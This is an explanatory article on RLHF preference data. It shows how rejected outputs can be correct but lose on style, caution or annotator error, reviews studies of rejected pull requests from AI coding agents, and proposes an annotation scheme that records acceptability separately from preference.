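# When rejected answers are still acceptable: separating correctness from style and caution in human preference data

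## What a rejection label records

Developers of AI systems collect human preference data by showing people two outputs for the same request and asking which is better. They then train the system to produce more outputs like the chosen ones and fewer like the rejected ones. This practice, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), treats the rejected output as bad, even though it was often good enough and lost because of its length, its layout or the reviewer's caution.

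Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level in Fahrenheit. One answer reads "212 °F". The other gives the same figure and adds that it equals 100 °C, that the boiling point falls with altitude, and that in Denver it is about 202 °F. Both are correct. An annotator (a person who labels data) finds the second answer too long for the question and picks the first. The dataset gains one row containing the request, the short answer marked "chosen" and the long answer marked "rejected", with nothing to show that the rejected answer was also correct.

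### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

In a preference pair, the rejected output is the one that lost the comparison. "Rejected" can also describe a single output that a reviewer declined. Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier than absolute scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the better of two.

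Some preference datasets record more than which answer was chosen. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), from NVIDIA, contains over 40,000 samples, each with three to five independent annotators. The annotators rated how much better the chosen answer was, from "slightly better" to "much better", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Much of this detail is often dropped before training. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale but reduced each rating to a binary signal for training, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

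The usual next step is a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to give any output a score. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places in a line of work on paired comparisons going back to 1927. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that A beats B is the logistic function σ of the difference:

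$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. For each pair, training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which shrinks as the chosen output's score rises relative to the rejected one's. A second round of training then pushes the language model towards outputs with high scores.

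Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For a request $x$, it scores an output $y$ by how far training has moved the output's log-probability:

$$s(y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

For a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$, the loss then has the same form as the reward model's:

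$$-\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. Each step raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. At the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both scores are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. At that step, the long, correct answer about boiling water gets the same weight as a wrong answer of 180 °F would.

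### Four reasons for a rejection

A response may be rejected because it is wrong, meaning that it fails a check against facts, tests or explicit instructions, as an answer of 180 °F does. In some domains, developers make sure that this is the only reason for rejection. For mathematics problems, Lambert describes pairs built automatically, with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. A verifier, such as an answer check or a test suite, sorts the solutions by correctness without using anyone's preferences. A rejection in such a dataset means "incorrect", to the extent that the verifier is reliable.

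The annotator may have disliked the answer's style, meaning its length, format, tone, wording or design, even though the two answers did not differ in correctness, as in the boiling-water pair. Style preferences can go either way; for example, an annotator may favor the longer answer or the shorter one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, and that preference data, unlike the labels of a mathematical dataset, are not ground truth.

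A reviewer may also reject an option because it seems risky. Suppose two software patches both fix a bug and pass every test, but one edits a single line and the other rewrites a function that many programs share. A reviewer who picks the one-line patch because less can go wrong is showing a caution preference, which means choosing the option that seems less risky even though the other is probably acceptable. Unlike a style preference, a caution preference is a guess about consequences that can turn out to be right.

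Finally, the annotator may have made a mistake by misreading the request, clicking the wrong button or getting tired. Others can't easily spot such mistakes. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which combines annotators' labels with data on how they read, includes a pair of responses to a user who wants interesting flavourings for beef patties. The rejected response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The chosen one suggests mayonnaise and mustard, then makes a remark about mayonnaise as a weapon. The annotator's gaze lingered on that remark. It may have amused the annotator, or the choice may have been a slip, and the label would be the same either way.

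Annotators often reject an answer for more than one of these reasons. For example, they might dislike its length and also half suspect, without checking, that one of its extra claims is false.

### Worse than the other, yet acceptable

An output is acceptable when it meets the task's stated requirements, even if a better one was available. A comparison cannot establish this, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves every preference probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine a zero point or a passing score. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a reward model a proxy trained from comparisons and "not an absolute measurement device".

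A single accept-or-decline decision does involve a passing mark, $t$, the score at which a reviewer is as likely to accept as to decline. The decision can be modeled with the same logistic curve, so that the chance of accepting an output with score $r$ is $\sigma(r - t)$. Suppose two outputs score 3 and 1, and the reviewer's passing mark is 0. The weaker output loses the comparison 88% of the time, but the reviewer accepts it 73% of the time when seeing it alone. If both scores were 4 points lower, the weaker output would still lose 88% of comparisons, but the reviewer would accept it only 5% of the time and the stronger output only 27% of the time. The two cases can therefore be distinguished using single decisions but not comparisons.

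The single decision has its own weakness because it depends on the reviewer's threshold. A reviewer with a threshold of 2 would accept the output with a score of 1 only 27% of the time, although the first reviewer usually accepted it. A reviewer can also decline an output for any of the four reasons above. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply, a common form of single-output feedback, may mean that the reply was false or that it was tedious.

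Some ways of building preference pairs show that a response can be worse than another and still be acceptable. Lambert gives a five-point rating scale on which 5 means excellent, 4 means "correct, clear, and useful" and 3 means acceptable but nothing special. One simple method of turning ratings into pairs matches the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose ratings came from a language model, uses this method. On Lambert's scale, the rejected response could be a 4, which is correct by definition. Lambert also points out that every response in a comparison may be incorrect, in which case the chosen one is merely the least bad.

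Annotators often accept several responses when the form lets them. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged three AI responses to each prompt separately, as acceptable or not. Counting each participant's judgments on one prompt as a case, they accepted more than one response in 225 of 321 cases. A forced choice among the same responses would have produced a winner every time. The study is small and its prompts concern contested matters of culture, religion and politics, so the proportion may not hold for factual questions. But for any kind of question, a training target that keeps only the winner cannot show whether a losing response was also valid.

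Even when annotators can flag bad pairs, a rejection label doesn't show whether the rejected response was valid. HelpSteer3-Preference let annotators mark "Neither response is valid" and removed any sample that received even one such mark. This filters out pairs in which both responses fail, but keeps both pairs with one valid response and pairs with two.

### A score made of three parts

A simple model shows how the reasons combine. Let the score difference between outputs A and B be a weighted sum of their differences in correctness, style and perceived risk:

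$$r_A - r_B = w_c\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + w_s\,\Delta_{\text{style}} - w_k\,\Delta_{\text{risk}}$$

The weights $w$ measure how much each feature matters to annotators, and each Δ is A's value minus B's. The formula has no term for mistakes, because a mistake happens after the annotator has formed a preference.

In the boiling-water pair the two answers are equally correct and carry the same risk, so the first and last terms are zero. Suppose that the short answer's advantage in style contributes 1.1. Then

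$$P(\text{short beats long}) = \sigma(1.1) \approx 0.75$$

and about 75% of annotators choose the short answer. That looks like solid agreement, and a dataset that records the majority choice would show a clear winner. The label nevertheless carries no information about correctness, which was equal by construction.

A 75% majority implies a total gap of about 1.1, but doesn't show how much of that gap comes from correctness and how much from style. A correctness term of 1.1 with no difference in style would produce this majority. So would a style term of 2.1 in favour of an answer that was worse on correctness by 1.0, and three in four annotators would then be choosing the less correct answer. A reward model that fits the 75% exactly learns a gap of 1.1 in both cases. It can separate the weights on correctness and style only if it is trained on pairs in which the two vary separately.

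In real ratings, the style weights are sizable. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) related features of AI responses to the ratings people gave them, holding constant the prompt, the model that wrote the response and its position on the screen. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, and lists and headings went with 1.93 more, so the annotator who preferred "212 °F" was going against the average taste. Refusal or disclaimer language went with 2.14 fewer points, so these raters, on average, marked down visible caution. These are associations, and a longer response may also contain more of what the user needed. The weights also vary with the request, with length counting for more and refusal language for less in conversations about controversial topics.

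The weighted sum inherits the simplifications of the Bradley–Terry model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that they often fail in practice: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only differences in that number matter, and who the annotator is does not. The last assumption affects how to read the 75%. Perhaps three-quarters of people always want the short answer and the rest always want the long one, or perhaps each person picks the short one three times out of four. The formula treats these two populations as the same.

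### Flipped labels and stable preferences

Flip noise is label error in which the truly better output ends up recorded as the rejected one. It can produce the same statistics as a matter of taste. If each label flips with probability ε, the chance that the record shows A as the winner becomes

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \varepsilon\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(r_A - r_B)\bigr)$$

Suppose A is correct and B is plainly wrong, so every attentive annotator prefers A, but a quarter of the labels are slips. A again wins 75% of the time. The rejected option is wrong in three quarters of the rows, and in the rest it is the correct answer, rejected by mistake. In the boiling-water dataset, the rejected option is correct in every row, and no annotator made an error, including the 25% who chose the long answer.

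Independent labeling mistakes and stable style preferences need different remedies. The mistakes tend to cancel out when more people label the same pair, and some training losses are designed to correct for them by assuming that a share of the labels is reversed. Adding annotators does not remove a stable preference for short answers. Reversing those labels would create a preference for long answers, and the model would still learn nothing about correctness.

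*Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions labelers who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Someone who knows the facts would call the resulting label flipped, but it accurately records what the labeler preferred at that moment. A second labeler with the same weakness would repeat it, so only a verifier or an expert who checks the answer itself can reveal the problem.

### Noise to remove, or information about what people want

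Much technical work takes the first reading. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, are noisy, based on a procedure that flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. It describes preference datasets as a mixture of valid signals and erroneous annotations, and warns that reward models tend to memorise the erroneous patterns. The concern is reasonable, since a reward model cannot discount a misclick. But flagged samples are not necessarily mistakes. In the boiling-water example, a quarter of the labels go against the majority although nobody erred, and a method that looks for labels that break the general pattern could flag them all.

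On the second reading, a label that does not track correctness still records what somebody wanted. Lambert argues that style is valuable to readers and closely tied to the information itself, and objects to dismissing RLHF as "just style transfer". If most people asking for a boiling point want only a number, a developer has good reason to learn that. Chua and colleagues go further and treat disagreement among their participants as evidence of several legitimate points of view, which picking a single winner would erase.

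In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that the meaning of annotator disagreement depends on the task. When annotators count how often a name occurs in a document, there is one true answer and disagreement is error. When they judge whether a text is sexist, they must draw on their own experience and beliefs, and disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Image classification lies in between. Kraus and Kroll also warn against forcing agreement where none exists. They retell the story of a team that classified television programmes by violence and pursued consistency so hard that it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

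Their scale sorts tasks, but a preference pair usually contains several tasks at once. Whether 212 °F is right belongs at the objective end, and whether the answer should mention Denver belongs near the subjective end. The same label can therefore be noise for a developer who wants to teach facts but good data for one who wants to teach brevity. Common filters don't account for that difference. Wang and colleagues discarded samples on which even the three closest annotators disagreed widely, reasoning that the task was overly subjective or that annotators had missed something important, but their filter doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

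Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt both readings for part of the data. They cite survey research in which people who were asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers, and they argue that some annotators also have no preference to report, especially on questions of value. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. To distinguish weak preferences from the absence of one, they propose testing whether annotators answer consistently when an item is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its options in a different order. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts.

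Consistency tests are good at catching slips and random answers, but they do not show what a stable preference is about. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit, noting that two annotators can both be perfectly consistent even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. An annotator who always picks the shorter answer would also pass, whether the longer one was true or false.

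## How often rejected work turns out to be acceptable

Even a perfectly consistent annotator can reject good work, so measuring how often this happens requires a second judgment of the rejected item by itself. Researchers have obtained such judgments by resubmitting work that reviewers once accepted, reading the discussions under rejected software changes, and asking raters to grade each answer as well as choose the better one. Their figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into one overall rate of how often rejected work is acceptable.

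The share of acceptable work that reviewers reject is easily confused with the share of rejected work that is acceptable. Suppose a driving examiner fails 10% of competent drivers and every incompetent one. If 90 of 100 candidates are competent, 9 competent drivers fail alongside 10 incompetent ones, so 47% of those who fail can drive. If only 20 are competent, the same examiner fails 2 of them and 80 incompetent ones, and the share drops to 2%. A developer who trains a model on rejected outputs needs to know what share of them is acceptable, but the most direct experiment, from software, measured how often reviewers reject acceptable work.

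### Human patches that maintainers sent back

Developers propose a change to a shared software project by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers, who control the code, then merge or close it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed proposed changes, or patches, to the software projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects that grades each proposed fix with automated tests.

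The patches included 47 that human developers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR asked them to review as they would in real life and either accept the patch or request changes. They accepted about 68% of the human patches and requested changes to the rest, even though their projects had previously merged all of them.

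The sample is small. If the maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 patches, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate is roughly 54% to 80%, so the underlying share of patches returned could be between 20% and 46%.

METR also asked the maintainers to rate how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, and only about 15% of them scored below 80%. The maintainers returned 32% of the human patches, so at least 17%, or about half of those returned, must have been sent back despite scoring 80% or more. METR concludes that maintainers' subjective judgment plays a role in the last stage of acceptance.

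Some features of the study may have lowered the acceptance rate. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every proposed change, although METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. The issues were also old, and a project's standards can change after it merges a patch, so a maintainer may have sent back code that was acceptable when it was written. Other features may have raised the rate. Maintainers could have recognised a patch that their project had already merged, and METR asked them not to insist on accompanying tests.

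A request for changes is also milder than a refusal. Normally, the author revises the patch and the maintainer reviews it again. The study stopped after the first review, so its 32% includes both patches that needed a small edit and patches that the maintainer would never have merged.

### Why maintainers returned AI patches

The same maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them, and the maintainers accepted only about a third to a half of those. Even after METR adjusted for how often the maintainers sent back human work, roughly half of the passing patches were not acceptable.

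The maintainers recorded a main reason for each patch they returned: it failed on core functionality, meaning that it had bugs or did not resolve the issue; it broke other code in the project; or it fell short on code quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also drew more complaints about core functionality. With Claude 4 Opus, many issues that had previously failed the tests now failed only on code quality. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasises that many of the rejections came from functional errors rather than style.

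The rejected patches that might be acceptable are mainly those returned for code quality, because a patch that does not fix the bug is not acceptable. A verbose patch that fixes the bug is acceptable if the request was only to fix it, but it fails a stated requirement if the request included following the project's coding standards.

The progress scores give a rough estimate of how many returned AI patches were nearly ready. Averaged over the five models, 34.9% of the issues had a patch that passed the tests but was returned by the maintainers. When METR instead counted a patch as successful if the maintainer scored it at 80% or above, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer success rate shrank to 23.8 percentage points. The 11.1-point difference comes from patches that scored at least 80% but were still returned. Maintainers therefore considered at least 32% of the returned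 AI patches that had passed the tests close to mergeable, compared with about half of the returned human patches. "Close to mergeable" is a looser standard than "acceptable", since a patch with a score of 80% may still contain a bug.

Automated graders can reject acceptable work too. METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This sample, drawn from three projects, is too small to show how common such rejections are elsewhere. OpenAI warns in an analysis of coding benchmarks that tests taken from pull requests can be overly strict, because developers write them to check one specific change and may not allow for other correct solutions.

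### Pull requests closed without a reason

Outside an experiment, maintainers often give no reason for a rejection. Five studies have examined rejected pull requests from AI coding agents, which write and submit code with little human involvement. Four draw on AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests from GitHub, so they are not independent.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests from five agents. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of them (38%) before they were closed. Another 142 duplicated work in a different pull request, 99 failed the project's automated builds or tests, and 24 added features that the maintainers did not want. Reviewers had identified an incorrect implementation in only 19 (3%). A further 38 pull requests were no longer accessible.

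*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared 545 rejected pull requests from agents with 109 from human developers. 69.0% of the agents' requests and 62.4% of the human ones received no explicit feedback, so AI authorship explains little of the lack of feedback. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier, separate set of 92 rejected pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Maintainers closed 59 of them without explanation and one because it introduced bugs or broke existing functions.

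Two of the studies looked at work where technical reasons for rejection might be expected to dominate. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, looked only at bug fixes, reasoning that people reject these for technical reasons more often than out of preference. They still found no clear reason for about half of the rejections. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied security-related changes, where maintainers blamed faulty code more often than in the other samples.

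| Study | Rejected pull requests | No review or no clear reason | Faulty code given as the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600, five agents | 38% | 3% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654, five agents and humans | 67.9% | about 1% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92, Claude Code | 64.1% | 1.1% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306, bug fixes | 49.3% | 5.6% |
| Rabbi and colleagues | 219, security-related | 38.8% | 10.5% |

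The last column leaves out automated build and test failures, which three of the studies counted separately. These failures accounted for 17% of the rejections in Ehsani and colleagues' sample, 6.9% among the bug fixes and 4.1% among the security changes.

The categories also depend on who does the classifying. Ehsani and colleagues and Nakashima and colleagues sampled the same five agents from the same collection, yet one team classified 38% as missing review and the other classified 69.0% of the agents' requests as missing feedback. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since a maintainer can look at a change and close it without commenting. Abujadallah and colleagues needed a third reader to resolve 93 of their 306 cases because the first two disagreed.

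The last column does not show that nearly all the rejected code worked. Among the agents' pull requests in the sample of Nakashima and colleagues, maintainers named bugs or broken compatibility in 1.1% and gave no feedback on 69.0%. The faulty share would be 1.1% if none of the unexplained requests had such faults, and 70.1% if all of them did. The discussions cannot narrow this range, and even the upper figure assumes that requests closed for other stated reasons had no bugs.

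That assumption is doubtful, because the researchers gave each pull request one primary reason. A maintainer who notices that a change duplicates another can close it without running the code, so the label "duplicate" doesn't show whether the code worked. Closure for inactivity doesn't show this either. The coding agent Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. Inactivity accounts for 32.1% of Devin's rejections in the sample of Nakashima and colleagues, and in many of those cases nobody had judged the code.

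Some pull requests recorded as rejected contain code that the project may have used. Ehsani and colleagues quote a maintainer who closed one pull request because another had consolidated its changes, so the code may well have entered the project anyway.

In other cases the code was correct but did not help. Watanabe and colleagues describe one such change, which maintainers closed because it did not address the software's actual performance bottlenecks. The work was acceptable if the request was for that particular edit, but not if it was for faster software.

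Acceptance is an equally unreliable sign of correctness. Rabbi and colleagues ran a static analyser, a program that looks for known weaknesses in code, on all 675 security-related pull requests in their data. It flagged new potential weaknesses in 104 of them, and maintainers had merged many of those 104. Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of the merged requests in their data needed revisions first, most commonly bug fixes. Labelling merged requests as good code and closed ones as bad code would mislabel some of each.

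### Declined code completions

A code completion tool suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it and keeps typing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of GitHub Copilot in which developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions.

De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) write in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* that a programmer may decline a suggestion because it is bad or because any suggestion at that moment is unwelcome. They note that these reasons probably overlap a good deal, and that a rejected suggestion can still be useful. For example, it might remind a programmer of a function's name but get the arguments wrong, and the programmer would then type the correct call by hand.

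They addressed this by separating whether a programmer wanted help from whether the programmer accepted the result. They were training a filter to decide when a completion tool should make a suggestion. They counted help as wanted whenever a programmer had called up a suggestion with a key command, even if the programmer then rejected it. They counted rejected automatic suggestions as unwanted. The filter could then learn when to make suggestions while depending less on how good the completion model was.

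Jiang and colleagues analysed logs of 66,329 code suggestions at a large technology company and found that acceptance varied a lot with the circumstances. Acceptance was more common among developers and in projects that had accepted many suggestions before, when more time had passed between suggestions, when less code came before the cursor, and in older versions of the editor. A model trained on such features predicted acceptance with 92.2% accuracy on a balanced dataset, where guessing would be right half the time.

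None of those features measures whether the suggested code was correct, though the editor's version may reflect quality indirectly, because the company confirmed that it correlates with the version of the AI model behind the suggestions. A 70% rejection rate could mean that most suggestions were useless or that many usable ones appeared at the wrong time, and someone would have to run the rejected code to find out which.

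### From rejection rates to the acceptable share

To turn a reviewer's strictness into the acceptable share of rejected work, one also needs the base rate $a$, the share of all submissions that are acceptable. If reviewers reject acceptable items with probability $p$ and unacceptable items with probability $q$, then

$$\text{acceptable share of rejections} = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + (1-a)\,q}$$

We can estimate $p$ as 0.32 from METR's human patches if we assume that everything the projects once merged was acceptable. We set $q$ to 0.95, a reasonable illustrative value for a careful reviewer. If 600 of 1,000 submissions are acceptable, reviewers reject 192 of those and 380 of the other 400, so 34% of the 572 rejected submissions are acceptable. That share would be 13% if only 300 submissions were acceptable, and 57% if 800 were.

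The calculation is simpler with odds. A rejection multiplies the odds that an item is acceptable by $p/q$, which here is about one third. With 600 acceptable submissions in 1,000, the odds fall from 3 to 2 before rejection to about 1 to 2 after it. Rejection is evidence against an item, but it does not outweigh a high base rate. When about 75% of submissions are acceptable, half of the rejected ones are too.

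The small number of human patches leaves $p$ uncertain. The table below keeps $q$ at 95% and uses the central value and both ends of the interval for METR's result.

| Acceptable share of submissions | Reviewers reject 20% of acceptable work | 32% | 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 13% | 17% |
| 60% | 24% | 34% | 42% |
| 80% | 46% | 57% | 66% |

Moving down a column changes the result more than moving along a row, so a better estimate of the base rate would help more than a better estimate of the reviewers' strictness. The 20% column also covers a less generous reading of METR's data. If the 15% of human patches that scored below 80% were unacceptable by current standards, and the maintainers returned all of them, then they returned only about 20% of the remaining patches.

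Reviewers who merge many flawed changes, as those in the security study did, have a lower $q$, so a larger share of the work they reject is acceptable. At a base rate of 60%, lowering $q$ to 70% raises that share from 34% to 41%.

METR's figure does not hold for every project. If reviewers rejected 32% of acceptable work and 95% of the rest, they would reject at least 32% of submissions, however much of the work was acceptable. But Ehsani and colleagues describe 33,596 agent pull requests, of which only 28.5% were not merged. Reviewers in those projects must have been more lenient, at least towards acceptable work.

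A team that has measured $p$ and $q$ for its own reviewers can estimate the base rate from the overall rejection rate $R$:

$$a = \frac{q - R}{q - p}$$

With METR's $p$, the assumed $q$ and a rejection rate $R$ of 50%, the base rate of acceptable work is about 71%, and about 46% of the rejected items are acceptable. This estimate holds only if the rejections are judgments of the work. Counting automatic closures and declined completions as rejections would inflate $R$ and make the submissions look worse than they were.

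### Losing responses in comparisons

Comparisons require a different calculation because one response has to lose even when both are good. Suppose each response is acceptable with probability $a$, independently of the other, and annotators always prefer an acceptable response to an unacceptable one. The loser is then acceptable only when both responses are, which happens with probability $a^2$. If $a$ is 30%, 60% or 80%, this probability is 9%, 36% or 64%, respectively. If annotators ignored acceptability, the loser would be acceptable with probability $a$.

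If annotators do better than chance but make some mistakes, the share of rejected responses that are acceptable falls between these two values. Responses to the same request tend to succeed or fail together, since an easy question usually gets two good answers. This makes pairs with two acceptable responses more common than $a^2$ suggests, which raises the lower value.

Measuring how often rejected answers are acceptable requires grading each answer separately. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected such grades from clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer*. The clinicians read two AI answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them, picked the better one, and graded both from −2 to +2 on criteria that included accuracy and harmlessness. A grade of −1 or lower meant a clinically meaningful failure.

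Clinicians graded the rejected answer at least as accurate as the chosen one in 39.0% of about 5,160 comparisons, and at least as harmless in 46.0%. Most of these cases were ties, since the rejected answer scored higher in only 2.1% of comparisons on accuracy and 4.0% on harmlessness. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion the clinicians graded.

A tie does not make the rejected answer acceptable, since both answers may have scored −1. A five-point scale can also hide differences that influenced the clinician's choice. The grades may be biased in the other direction too, because the same clinician picked the winner and graded both answers, and might have graded the preferred one a little more generously.

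These figures compare the two answers and do not show how many rejected answers passed, but the study's failure rates set a rough minimum. Among the twelve models that Elhassan and colleagues list, between 5.0% and 18.0% of harmlessness grades were failures. Half of the compared answers are rejected, so even if every failing answer lost, the failure rate among rejected answers would be twice the overall rate. With an overall rate of 18%, at least 64% of rejected answers would pass on harmlessness.

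This minimum depends on the harmlessness failure rate used. Elhassan and colleagues found rates of 22.0% for short case descriptions and 36.9% for long ones. An overall rate halfway between these would lower the minimum to 41%. Both calculations assume that the answers in the comparisons failed about as often as all the graded answers. The share of rejected answers that were acceptable overall may be lower still, because an answer can be harmless but inaccurate, and some models failed on accuracy in more than a third of their grades.

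Comparisons of professional work also do not measure how often the rejected work was acceptable. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from the work of experts in 44 occupations, uses head-to-head comparison by human experts as its primary measure.

For general chat and safety data, we can count the acceptable rejected responses directly if the dataset includes a judgment of each response as well as the preference. HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from NVIDIA, has a separate correctness rating for each response. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, labels each response as safe or unsafe. A safe response can still be false or fail to answer the question, so the share of rejected responses labeled safe may overstate the share that is acceptable.

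Public arenas, where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, can collect similar evidence by offering a "both good" vote. But a visitor who likes both responses and slightly prefers one will probably vote for that one, so the share of "both good" votes is likely to understate how often both responses were acceptable.

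## Collecting labels that record acceptability and preference separately

If a dataset stores only the winner of each comparison, someone has to reread the losing outputs to find out which were acceptable. It takes less work to ask annotators, while they are comparing the outputs, whether each one meets the requirements and which one they prefer.

### The annotation procedure

The work has five steps:

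1. Write the acceptability standard, a list of what an output must do to satisfy this request, before anyone sees the outputs.
2. Judge each output alone against the standard, as acceptable, unacceptable or uncertain. If it is unacceptable, name the requirement it fails.
3. Compare the two outputs and choose one, or call a tie.
4. Record the preference strength.
5. Record the reason for the choice.

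Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used a similar order in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which added comparisons to NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Annotators rated each of two responses on five scales, including helpfulness and correctness, then recorded which response they preferred and how strongly, and wrote a justification. However, the scales have no passing score, so a middling correctness rating doesn't show whether the response was acceptable.

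A hard part of writing a standard is deciding when form counts as a requirement. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines treat a table as part of following instructions if the user asks for one, and otherwise as formatting, which matters less. In one of their examples, the user asks for a list with lower-case markers starting from "d", and the losing response breaks that instruction by using capital letters. For most requests, the choice between "d" and "D" would be a matter of style. The guidelines also count implied requirements, so a request for a five-day trip to Portugal focused on surfing calls for a five-day itinerary in Portugal with a lot of surfing.

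Judging each output alone matters because an adequate answer can look poor beside an excellent one. A team can reduce this effect by showing the outputs one at a time, or by giving steps 2 and 3 to different people. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators gave both ratings and preferences, and the gap between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference between them. The two measures may agree because they capture the same thing, or because annotators kept their answers consistent.

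Annotators should record which output they prefer even when only one passes. If they prefer the output that failed, they have either made a mistake or cared more about style or risk than about the failed requirement, and a reviewer can find out which.

The order of the outputs should be random. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators leaned towards the response they had read last. Random order rules out the first explanation. Keeping each annotator's answers, not just the average, makes repeat-labelling checks possible later.

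### A completed record

The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines include a pair of answers about photosynthesis. Response 1 describes the two stages in a numbered list and the effects of low and high light in bullet points. Response 2 covers the same ground more briefly in three plain paragraphs. The standard, the two verdicts and the reason category in the record below are illustrative, and the rest follows the guidelines.

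| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Describe photosynthesis, how light intensity affects it, and how plants have adapted to changes in light |
| Standard | Describes the process correctly; explains the effect of more and less light; gives at least one adaptation; contains no serious factual error |
| Response 1, judged alone | Acceptable |
| Response 2, judged alone | Acceptable |
| Preferred | Response 1 |
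| Strength | Slightly better |
| Reason category | Style: formatting, with extra detail as a lesser reason |
| Reason in words | Both answer correctly, but Response 1 has better style and formatting and gives more facts |

The fuller record shows that Response 2 was a good answer, while an ordinary preference dataset would show only that it lost, and perhaps by how much. A developer could therefore use this pair to teach formatting without treating Response 2 as an example of bad biology.

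### What "better" can mean

Preference strength looks as if it should separate errors from matters of taste, with "much better" for a wrong answer and "slightly better" for a stylistic difference. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines do not divide the labels that way:

| Label | When there is a gap in correctness or instruction following | When there is no such gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | Not allowed | Minor differences in clarity or formatting, or personal taste |
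| Better | The loser is wrong or ignores the instructions, and the winner is misleading or follows only some of them | Both are correct, and the winner is clearer or better formatted |
| Much better | One answer is correct and the other is not | Major differences in readability and formatting |

A developer who kept only the "much better" pairs to collect clear errors could still pick up correct answers that lost because they were hard to read. Only the "slightly better" label rules out a difference in correctness, and even then both answers may share an error.

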